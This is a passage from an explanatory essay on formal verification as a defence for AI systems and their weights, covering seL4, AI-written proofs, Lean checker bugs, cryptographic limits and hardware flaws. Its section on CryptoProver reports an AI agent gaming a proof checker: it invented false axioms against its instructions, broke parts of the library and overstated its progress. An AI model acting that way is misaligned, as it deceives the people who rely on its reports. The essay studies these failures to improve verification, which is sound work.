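The strong specification prevents this by defining the one correct reply to each request, so the reply can't contain anything else. A useful specification for the receiving program would likewise have to define where each message goes, which memory the program may read and what it may send out.

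### Leaks and permitted harm

Even an exact specification of a program's replies leaves out how long they take. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong one. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, so it meets the specification. But a guess whose first three letters are right takes slightly longer to fail than one with only the first two right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of having to search about 209 billion possible passwords.

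The proof of correctness is still valid here because the specification doesn't include time. Programmers can write code whose timing doesn't depend on the secret, and prove that it has this property. Ho and colleagues mention Jasmin, a programming language for cryptography whose users have proved resistance to timing attacks. Their own proofs for SymCrypt cover only correctness. The code does follow the timing-safe style, and the SymCrypt team tests the compiled program separately for leaks.

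Other harms are allowed by any specification that would be of use to the owner. The essay imagines a shopping assistant whose specification forbids orders above the customer's credit limit. An attacker who gained partial control of it could still buy many things below the limit. A stricter rule, that the customer must approve each order, would stop this, though not a customer whom the attacker had fooled. A program that lets the AI company's administrators make backups is likewise working correctly on the day one of them sells a copy of the weights. (For a trained model the difficulty is worse, because nobody knows how to write down precisely what counts as good advice.)

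### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about a large piece of working software concerns seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel decides which programs can use which memory and devices, so an attacker who controls it controls every program running on it. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof that seL4's code, about 8,700 lines of C, does only what its specification allows. The proof took about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

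The memory errors described in the previous section therefore can't occur in the verified code. Later proofs showed that one program can't change another's data without permission (integrity) or read it without permission (confidentiality), although the confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. Another proof extended the result from the C code to the instructions the chip runs, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate it.

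The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools and methods for it. That is roughly 435 lines of code per person-year. Linux has some 40 million lines, so a proof of Linux would take about 90,000 person-years at this rate. It would actually take longer, because large programs have more interacting parts, which makes them harder to prove per line.

For most purposes, though, Linux doesn't need to be verified. A small verified kernel can run unverified software in separate compartments and guarantee that an attacker who takes over one compartment can't reach the others except through channels the owner has opened. Firefox's sandbox also separates software into compartments, but the mechanisms that enforce the separation have flaws.

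### The helicopter test

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried this approach on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, hired attackers could easily take over its computers. Engineers then rebuilt the software in stages, using seL4 to divide an onboard computer into compartments and writing critical parts in languages that prevent memory errors. They left some ordinary software, including a copy of Linux that handled a camera, in a separate compartment.

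The organisers let the attackers start with control of the camera's compartment and gave them six weeks to go further. The attackers could crash that compartment, but they could not get out of it or interfere with the flight.

One team's failed six-week attack is modest evidence by itself, and AI attackers like those that now break into hardened test networks didn't exist then. The result is more persuasive alongside the proof, which gives a reason to expect that attackers can't escape through the kernel. The test checked whether the engineers had overlooked an easier way out when they assembled the whole system. The helicopter's other software had no comparable proof, and its safety depended on the walls between compartments and on how carefully engineers had chosen the channels through them.

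### "The defender just wins"

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) draws a much bolder conclusion from HACMS. In *flexHEG*, a talk mostly about secure hardware, he claims the programme showed that people can build software with no exploitable bugs at all. He argues that if attackers and defenders both become as capable as possible, then in software "the defender just wins".

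The claim is consistent with the depletion model, in which even an attacker who finds every flaw has no chance against a program with none. Extra intelligence also helps the defender more, since it makes proofs easier to find but can't help an attacker find an exploit where none exists.

What the claim describes seems possible, provided that the specification rules out everything the owner wants to prevent and the machine behaves as the proof assumes. Davidad excludes from it tampering with equipment before delivery and electromagnetic attacks on the hardware, and he is less certain about security against physical attack, though he has a design for it. But the claim overstates what HACMS showed. In that programme, a team of skilled attackers could not get past a verified kernel into the flight controls, which does not prove that all of the software was free of flaws.

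The AI company's model runs on specialised chips, usually from Nvidia, and an operating system can use such a chip only through a driver, a program that passes it instructions and data. Davidad points out that somebody would still have to add Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verify them. He expects this to take a great deal of intellectual labour, some of which AI can perhaps already do.

### Proofs written by AI

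Proof writing suits AI systems unusually well because the checker rejects a faulty proof within minutes, and the AI can then try again, thousands of times if necessary. When an AI writes ordinary code, a flaw may go unnoticed for years.

SymCrypt is a good example of how much work verification takes. Ho and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust with 237,160 lines of Lean, including about 125,000 lines of proofs written by AI agents. Some of the Rust code is already in use, and the rest is experimental. Early in the project, the team took about six months to verify one difficult layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to specify, program and verify a whole new algorithm, followed by a few days of human review.

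The estimated cost for SymCrypt is a few dollars per line of Rust, or about $50,000 for the whole project at three dollars a line. If a person-year costs $150,000, seL4's proof cost about $345 a line. The real gap is smaller, because the SymCrypt estimate excludes the people who built the tools and reviewed the specifications, and seL4 is a different kind of program. But the gap is probably still large, and it is growing as AI models improve. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and cost 40% as much.

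Verified code can also be fast. The verified SHA-3 code ran 8% faster than SymCrypt's older C version, and the main ML-KEM operations ran 30% to 40% faster, but SHA-2 was about 40% slower. Hotz's objection that bug-free programming loses to faster competitors looks weaker for code like this than it did in 2023.

### How an AI can cheat at proofs

A proof checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. An agent told to finish a proof can therefore cheat by adding an assumption or proving something easier. Sun, Fong and colleagues saw this happen while developing CryptoProver, a system that writes proofs for existing Rust code (*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, 2026).

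Researchers tried an early version of the agent on curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, after removing its human-written proofs. Over 24 runs, which cost $1,452, the agent reported that it had completed 97.1% of the work. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms (statements that the checker accepts without proof) that it had made up. Ten of the 11 were false. The most extreme amounted to the claim that any string of bytes is the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken different parts of the library.

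The agent invented axioms even though its instructions forbade it. The only rule it never broke was a ban on changing the specification, which a program enforced. Sun and colleagues therefore turned their other rules into automatic checks too. The finished system rejects any round of work that adds an axiom, weakens a specification, breaks another module, edits the checking tools or looks up the old proofs in the project's history. It also starts each task in a new session, because the agent had invented its axioms late in long sessions. In a new session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

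In the main test, people supplied the specifications of the library's public functions, mathematical facts including 48 axioms, and the order in which to work through the modules. Claude Fable 5 then wrote every intermediate specification and proof in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99, without changing the library's code. Running the same model without the checks and special tools cost $1,117.17, and it reported that it had finished when seven errors remained.

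The library's earlier human proof had taken three people five months, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are only roughly comparable. The five months are calendar time, while the 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent preparing the specifications and the system itself. The researchers also tuned CryptoProver on this library. A trial on another library, the chacha20 encryption code from the RustCrypto project, took 15 minutes and $4.14 once people had written the specification, but it was a small and convenient target. The proofs for both libraries show that the code gives correct results, but they don't cover timing or other leaks.

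### The proof of Signal's compiled code

Google DeepMind has attempted a more ambitious proof for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages on the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that a system called AlphaProof Code had verified the protocol's core protections down to the instructions that a chip runs.

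A proof about source code normally applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. DeepMind's researchers instead verified the compiled program, built for the ARM chips found in most phones but running under Linux. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents first wrote a model in Lean of the chip's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. People and agents then drew up the specifications. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the behaviour of the compiled code.

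That makes about 6.5 million lines, whereas Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million", perhaps because it counts only part of the work. The amount people must take on trust is more useful for judging the result. Libnanews puts this at about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, or 0.4% of the total. Lean checks the rest. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and agents flagged about 1% of the material for people to recheck.

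The proofs cover how two people set up a shared secret and how their apps keep replacing the keys during a conversation. Replacing the keys limits the damage if one is stolen. Someone who steals today's key shouldn't be able to read yesterday's messages, and once the thief has lost access to the phone, new keys should protect later messages too. The proofs establish properties of this kind, along with confidentiality and authentication, which means that each person is really talking to the other. They assume that the underlying encryption routines work as intended.

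The researchers also tested whether their specifications were strong enough to be useful. They put two bugs that had been fixed long ago back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases AlphaProof Code proved that the altered program was insecure. A specification that was too weak would not have ruled out these bugs. However, the test covered only two bugs, both known in advance, so it is limited evidence about mistakes that nobody has thought of.

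The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, according to the *Wired* report quoted with approval in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). This is the result one hopes for with well-studied code, and the project gives much better reason to believe that the flaws aren't there.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified a small test program built around Signal's library for two-person conversations, not the entire library. The proof doesn't cover the app's screens, its group chats or the phone's operating system, although some press accounts give the impression that all of Signal is now proven safe. Tom's Hardware adds that the proof probably wouldn't catch an altered version of the app that secretly copied messages.

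Google DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the work cost, and that earlier verification of parts of Signal's code made it faster. So four weeks isn't a fair estimate of how long a newcomer would need to verify an unfamiliar program, even with the same AI.

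| Project | What the proof covers | Size of proof | Reported effort | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | About 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years | Everything |
| SymCrypt | 16,680 lines of Rust | 237,160 lines, including specifications | A few dollars per line of Rust, plus human review | Tools, and design and review of specifications |
| curve25519-dalek | Public functions of four main modules | 196 proof functions | 11.4 hours and $467, after preparation | Public specifications, basic facts and order of work |
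| Signal | Compiled code for conversations between two people | About 6.5 million lines | Four weeks, cost undisclosed | Scope, and joint work on and review of specifications |

### From encryption to a whole server

When AI writes the proofs, most of the human work shifts to the specifications. The DeepMind researchers quoted by Tom's Hardware found that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Ho and colleagues also warn that agents still try to weaken the statements they must prove, so people must read those statements carefully.

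This is easiest for cryptography, because standards bodies have already published exact descriptions of what the programs should compute. Ho and colleagues could copy them into Lean almost line by line, and the core specifications for SymCrypt are only 2,827 lines long. Nobody has published a standard for the AI company's receiving program, so the company would have to decide what each kind of message is allowed to cause. Correct proofs would not catch anything it left out. Still, at three dollars a line, proofs for a 5,000-line program would cost $15,000, which is very little to protect the weights.

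Nvidia's drivers would be harder to verify. At the same price per line, proofs for a million lines of driver code would cost about $3 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, but that price comes from code that mostly does arithmetic on lists of numbers. A driver handles many tasks at once and works directly with memory addresses. Aeneas supports neither concurrency nor raw pointers, the Rust feature for using such addresses. The seL4 and Signal projects show that other methods can handle addresses, but no project described here shows what verifying a driver for a modern AI chip would cost. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

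AI is also speeding up work on the tools that verified software depends on. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs faithfully, into Lean in six weeks. The original proof took six years, according to Tom's Hardware. The agents had that proof to work from, so they were mostly translating, but a compiler in Lean could connect to the growing number of proofs already written in Lean.

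A verified program also has to stay verified when its programmers change it. Signal already does this for the core of one new component. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that its proofs run automatically whenever someone edits the code and flag any change that breaks a property they rely on. Signal's own engineers can maintain and extend the proofs. A mistake that violates a property the proofs cover then stops the update before release, so new flaws of that kind can't keep replacing fixed ones, as new flaws did in Firefox and Linux.

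## What a proof of security takes for granted

Suppose the AI company has a proof that no message can make its receiving program run an outsider's instructions. The proof assumes that the specification matches what the company meant, the checker rejects bad proofs, the supporting software works and the chip behaves as its manual describes. If the program uses encryption, the proof also assumes that the cipher is hard to break. All of these belong in M, the list of assumptions behind a security claim. An attacker who can't find a flaw in the proof can still look for a false assumption.

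### A verified program with two flaws

lean-zip is a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, because an AI that knew the code was verified might give up early, and then left Claude to attack the program. Claude mostly used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours and also built 48 files by hand, modelled on past flaws in zlib, the standard library for the same job. It found no memory error in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two flaws that the proofs didn't cover.

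The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 memory cells, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It did this sum in 64 binary digits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ or more wrapped around to a small number. Claude's file was 156 bytes long but claimed to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime therefore reserved

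(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 − 2⁶⁴ = 23

cells and then copied in data that didn't fit. The overlong customer name described earlier does the same kind of damage. The theorem remained true, because it treats data as a mathematical list that has no neighbouring cells to overwrite. The false assumption was that the runtime stores such lists correctly.

The Lean release notes (2026) record a fix on 14 April. The developers also added checks to similar sums, so that a future mistake of this kind should crash the program instead of corrupting memory. A crash would make the program unavailable but preserve its integrity.

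The other flaw was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. It accepted a file's stated size without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Ordinary unzip programs compare the stated size with the file's real size. The agents had proved no theorems about the archive reader, so this flaw didn't contradict any of their proofs. It broke the assumption that every part of a "verified program" is verified. In the four-part claim, the system S did not include the archive reader.

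As kirancodes.me points out, the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is the more remarkable result. But the theorems may be only part of the reason. Lean is a memory-safe language, and the archive reader's own code had no memory errors either, although nobody had proved anything about it.

### Whether the specification matches what people meant

The round-trip theorem for lean-zip requires less than it seems to. A program that returned every file unchanged, in both directions, would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, and attackers usually make their files some other way. The project's other proofs, about the details of the compression format, cover some of what this theorem leaves out. One way to see what a proof guarantees is to imagine the worst program that would still meet the specification.

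AI makes such gaps easier to overlook, even when no agent weakens the statement it has to prove. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, and June Andronick now run the verification company Proofcraft. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. If one model writes both the specification and the program, it can put the same misunderstanding into both, and the checker will find no conflict between them.

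According to the same report, Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by testing the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in promoting testing, but his experience fits the other cases.

Suppliers and customers can also disagree about what a proof was supposed to cover. In February 2026, researchers published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, the company whose proofs cover part of Signal. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which gives the researchers' side of a bitter dispute, quotes Cryspen's reply that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Both sides could be right, since the libraries are only partly verified. In 2011, testers of the CompCert compiler likewise found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but some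 in the unverified code around them. Customers still run the whole library, so an attacker can target the unverified parts.

### Whether the proof checker is sound

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A single failure makes every result suspect. Suppose a checker accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so any two numbers a and b are equal. The faulty remainder routine in the previous section returned 3,329 when the right answer was 0. Anyone who could prove 0 = 1 could prove in one more line that 3,329 = 0, and the checker would certify the routine as correct.

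Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in its kernel within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found the one they fixed on 22 July. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, which is possible because a Lean file can contain programs that construct proofs automatically. According to Lean's release notes, such programs already had cruder ways to cheat. The developers therefore recommend using a separate tool called comparator to check proofs from anyone who might be dishonest. This bug didn't affect comparator.

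The bug that they fixed on 28 July could get past comparator. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved this. The kernel accepted Kumar's disproof only because of the bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the kernel dropped some parts of certain data definitions before checking them, so a malformed part could go undetected. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.

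*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) is a security advisory about the same bug, with a demonstration that proves 0 = 1. Brossard credits Gopinathan with the discovery, whereas Lean's release notes credit Kumar. He also wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, although the release notes date one to 28 July. Neither discrepancy affects his main point, which is that checking a proof's axioms doesn't reveal this bug. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, which would expose an agent that had made up its own, like the one that cheated on Signal's library, but the list for this proof was empty.

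Organisations that use Lean proofs as evidence of security therefore need to recheck them with the repaired kernel. For most proofs this only takes computer time. An honest author is very unlikely to write the strange definitions that trigger such a bug, so nearly all existing proofs should pass. The danger comes from authors who gain by having a false proof accepted, which could include an AI agent trained to satisfy the checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that AI systems are very good at exploiting these bugs and that "this is going to keep happening".

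The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fixed definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and two of those bugs could get past comparator when nobody also ran an external checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which checked the seL4 proof.

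### Two checkers and one false proof

One remedy is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. Lean's developers list a reference kernel written in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

But Kumar's false disproof also passed nanoda. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, nanoda and the official kernel had unrelated bugs. nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but failed to check a particular name inside it. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a version of nanoda one week newer would have rejected the disproof. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

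Suppose each checker has an exploitable bug on 10% of days. Two independent checkers would both have one on 1% of days, and three on 0.1%. If the second checker is a copy of the first, the figure stays at 10%. Attackers will succeed more often than this, because they can wait for a day when every checker has a bug, and an AI that finds a bug in one kernel may soon find one in another. Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

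That would help defenders as well. A proof kernel is small and changes slowly, so people could eventually find and fix all its flaws, unlike those of a browser. People can also verify the checker. *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) describes a proof that the Milawa proof assistant, which has a kernel of about 2,000 lines, is sound, from the rules of its logic down to the instructions the chip runs. Another proof assistant had to check that proof, so we still have to trust the second assistant, but a false result would now require mistakes in both. We also have to trust the logic itself, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The July bugs were mistakes in Lean's code, not in its logic.

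### When the checker relies on compiled code

A sound kernel can also accept a false claim if it relies on another program. Lean lets an author prove a claim by compiling and running a function, which is much faster than having the kernel evaluate the function step by step. The proof then depends on the compiled function always returning the result its definition requires.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how researchers proved a contradiction in Lean. They used Lean to extract a one-byte piece of a text, starting at an astronomically distant position. By definition the result is an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From this contradiction the researchers derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines in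 Anthropic's genuine Lean proof.

Lean lists the compiler among the axioms of such a proof, so a careful reader would have noticed the extra assumption. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

Engineers who verify the compiled instructions, as the seL4 and Signal projects did, no longer have to trust the compiler or the runtime, but they have to trust a description of the chip.

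### Proofs about software and proofs about the world

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than software. Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed that powerful AI should run only on hardware that requires a proof of safety, and that DNA synthesis machines and drones should require such proofs too. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that people fear most, and Omohundro replied at length.

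Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate computer and software faults account for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%. Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

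Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to predict everything, because they can choose designs that are easy to prove things about. A weight on a frictionless spring is a simple example. If the weight has mass m and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k and is stretched by a distance x, then the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). This limit holds forever, and nobody has to simulate the motion. Omohundro also pointed to bridges, which engineers design with well-tested rules. An AI could prove that its design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof.

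Another participant objected that the rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries, and said that proofs would have to cover every attack those adversaries could make, which is much harder than encoding the existing rules.

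Dickson's objections have very different force for the AI company's receiving program and for a machine that must never make a dangerous virus:

| Objection | Receiving program | DNA synthesis machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has exact rules for how the system behaves | Fails, if the chip follows its manual | Holds, because nobody can predict the effects of every sequence |
| Nobody can define the harm precisely | Holds in part, because the company must decide what each message may cause | Holds |
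| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | Fails, because the program sets its own | Holds for the bodies that a virus might infect |
| Outsiders can't tell whether the real machine matches the proof | Holds | Holds |

Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He accepted that it would get better at proving theorems, but expected modelling and specification to remain hard. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026. Proofs were cheap by 2026, which supports Omohundro's optimism about proving, but specifications are still difficult, as Dickson expected.

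According to another comment in the exchange, proofs help an AI system's owner more than they help its possible victims. Engineers need a specification of a program to prove that it resists attack, but to prove that it will never harm anything else, they would need to describe everything it might affect, including undiscovered flaws in strangers' databases. They can prove that a program sends nothing out, but such a program can't do much useful work. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, likewise favours using AI to write verified software but rejects this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

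### Could unlimited intelligence only try every key?

Cryptography seems to offer a guarantee that holds against any intelligence. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose placing a rule-checking module between an AI and the machinery it controls, and protecting the module with cryptography. They argue that even an AI with "infinite intelligence" could break a cipher only by trying every key, provided that the cipher's mathematical assumptions hold and nobody leaks the key. (They also exclude direct attacks on hardware and assume that people can write adequate safety rules.)

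Trying every possible 256-bit key is hopeless. Wang and colleagues imagine eight billion people each contributing a 128-core processor that tests one key per core per clock cycle. Even then, the search would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years on average.

Faster computers wouldn't change this much, because physics limits the energy cost of ordinary computing. Erasing one binary digit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum is known as the Landauer limit. If a computer erases just one digit for each key, at the 2.7 kelvin of deep space, counting through all the keys takes

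E = 2²⁵⁶ × kT ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules.

The Sun would need about 2.5 × 10²⁰ years to give off that much energy. Turning the Sun's entire mass into energy would supply less than a ten-millionth of that amount.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for the smallest version of AES, which has 2¹²⁸ keys. The minimum is then about 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a large power station produces in about 100 days. This version is protected because real chips use many billions of times more energy per key than the theoretical minimum. The limit applies only to computers that erase information, so a reversible computer could in principle avoid it, though it would still have to go through all the keys.

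### Shortcuts that avoid the search

A better mathematician would try to avoid the search. Suppose a secret consists of the two prime factors of 8,051. Someone who tries the primes in order will find the smaller factor on the 23rd attempt. But 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), so the factors are 83 and 97. This shortcut works only when the factors are close together, and the factors in real keys are chosen to be further apart. Mathematicians have also found general methods that are faster than trying every prime. For a common size of RSA key, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, the best known method takes roughly 2¹¹² steps, although there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ primes to try.

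So the claim by Wang and colleagues is already false for factoring, the first problem on their own list of hard problems. It is closer to the truth for AES. After more than 25 years of public study, the best attacks known against the full cipher in normal use are only a few times faster than trying every key. This is good evidence about what human cryptographers can find, but weaker evidence about what a much better mathematician could find.

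New ideas sometimes defeat a cipher suddenly. SIKE was a candidate for new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used mathematics that had been available since the 1990s, and it worked even though the number of possible keys had not changed.

Nobody has proved that any practical cipher with short, reusable keys is free of such shortcuts. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics that asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking a guessed key is quick, so if every such problem is also quick to solve, then finding the key is quick too, and no cipher of this kind remains secure as its keys get longer. Cryptographers therefore usually prove conditional results, which show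 that anyone who could break a protocol could also solve some problem that people believe to be hard.

### Quantum search

Quantum computers can search faster than ordinary ones, but the speedup has a proven limit. A quantum computer can assign every possible key a number called an amplitude, and the chance of reading out a key is the square of its amplitude. With four keys, each amplitude starts at ½, so each key has a 25% chance.

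One round of Grover's algorithm, the standard method of quantum search, first reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude. This leaves the amplitudes at ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. The computer then replaces each amplitude a with 2 × ¼ − a. The three wrong keys end up at 0 and the right one at 1, so the computer is certain to read out the right key after one round, while an ordinary search might need three attempts.

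With N possible keys, a quantum search takes about (π/4)√N rounds. A 256-bit key still requires about 2¹²⁸ rounds, or nearly 10²² years at a billion rounds a second. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would take one machine about 460 years, and a million machines working together less than six months. No existing quantum computer is close to being able to run such a search, but the possibility is a good reason to choose the longer key.

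Mathematicians have proved that a quantum method that can only test keys cannot succeed with substantially fewer than √N tests. This limit applies to any attacker, however intelligent. But real attackers can also study a cipher's design, and that is enough to break some ciphers. Shor's algorithm uses the structure of factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves to solve all three problems quickly on a large quantum computer. Wang and colleagues name these problems as the basis of modern cryptography, and new standards such as ML-KEM were developed because of this threat.

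### The one-time pad

One cipher is secure without any assumption about hard problems. The one-time pad uses a random key as long as the message and never uses it again. Suppose that a broker's client sends a four-letter order. The client numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and shifts each letter of the order by a random amount, starting again at A after Z. An eavesdropper sees XQKK:

| Possible key | Decrypted order |
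|---|---|
| 16, 2, 25, 7 | HOLD |
| 5, 12, 25, 25 | SELL |

Both keys are equally likely, and the same is true of the key for each of the other 456,974 four-letter combinations. For any message m and any encrypted text c,

P(m | c) = P(m).

The eavesdropper's best guess after seeing the encrypted text is therefore the same as before. Trying every key doesn't help, because it produces a list of every possible message. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and it holds no matter how intelligent the eavesdropper is or how fast their computer is.

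The guarantee covers only confidentiality. An attacker who knows that the order is HOLD can, without the key, shift the encrypted letters by the difference between HOLD and SELL, and the broker will read SELL. Other methods can detect such changes without assuming that any computational problem is hard to solve, but they use up more secret random numbers. The guarantee also fails if anyone uses the key twice, because subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the key and reveals how the two messages differ.

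Omohundro complained that people rarely use this unconditional kind of cryptography, but there is a practical reason. To protect a terabyte of weights with a one-time pad, the AI company would need a terabyte of random key and would have to keep it as secret as the weights themselves. With any cipher, the company would also have to decrypt the weights whenever the model ran, so an intruder who could read the chips' memory at that moment wouldn't need to break the cipher.

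## How hardware flaws differ from software flaws

A proof about software describes an abstract machine, in which a stored 1 stays a 1 until an instruction changes it and adding two numbers produces only their sum. In the AI company's physical server, each stored 1 is a small electric charge that leaks away, and each addition takes time, draws current and warms the chip. Engineers choose voltages, distances and timings so that the server almost always behaves like the abstract machine.

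An attacker tries to cause the exceptions on purpose. Someone with physical access to the server can use special tools for this, but an attacker can trigger some hardware flaws just by running a program on the machine.

### A design error in AMD's processors

Engineers describe a chip's logic in a language that resembles a programming language, and they make some of the same mistakes as programmers. In August 2024, Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security firm IOActive announced a mistake, which they called Sinkclose, that had been in AMD's processors since about 2006.

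AMD's processors have a mode called System Management Mode, which has more privileges than the operating system. A computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, uses this mode for jobs such as controlling the power supply. The code for these jobs sits in a region of memory that the operating system can't read or change. But some old devices used the same addresses, so AMD kept a compatibility switch that redirects reads of data in that region to a device. The operating system's kernel could turn this switch on. The protected code would then start as usual but read its data from the wrong place, and an attacker could use this to make it run other instructions.

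AMD had documented the switch, and Nissim told *Wired* he had read the relevant page about a thousand times before noticing the problem. The switch and the memory protection each worked as designed, but AMD's engineers had overlooked what happens when an attacker combines them.

An attacker must already control the kernel to exploit Sinkclose. AMD compared this to opening a bank's deposit boxes after getting past the alarms, the guards and the vault door. The comparison is fair about the difficulty but understates what the attacker gains. Malicious code in System Management Mode is invisible to the operating system and can survive reinstalling it. If the AI company found an intruder on its server and rebuilt all the software, it couldn't be sure that the intruder had gone.

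### Leaks from work done too early

A processor can do hundreds of additions in the time it takes to read one number from main memory, so when the next step depends on a number that hasn't arrived, a modern processor predicts the outcome and carries on. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. According to the processor's manual, discarded work has no effect on the program. But the processor has also copied data into its cache, a small store of recently used data that it can read faster than main memory, and that data stays there.

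Suppose a program on a shared server holds a list of 100 items and refuses requests for any other item. An attacker makes valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then asks for item 5,000, which lies in someone else's data. The processor reads that byte before the check finishes and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next. When the check fails, the processor discards both results. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 places. The fastest is the one the processor already read, which reveals the value of the secret byte.

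This is a side channel, like the password check that took longer when more letters were right. The programmer could have prevented that leak by writing better code, but here the byte leaks even though the code has the correct check in the correct place.

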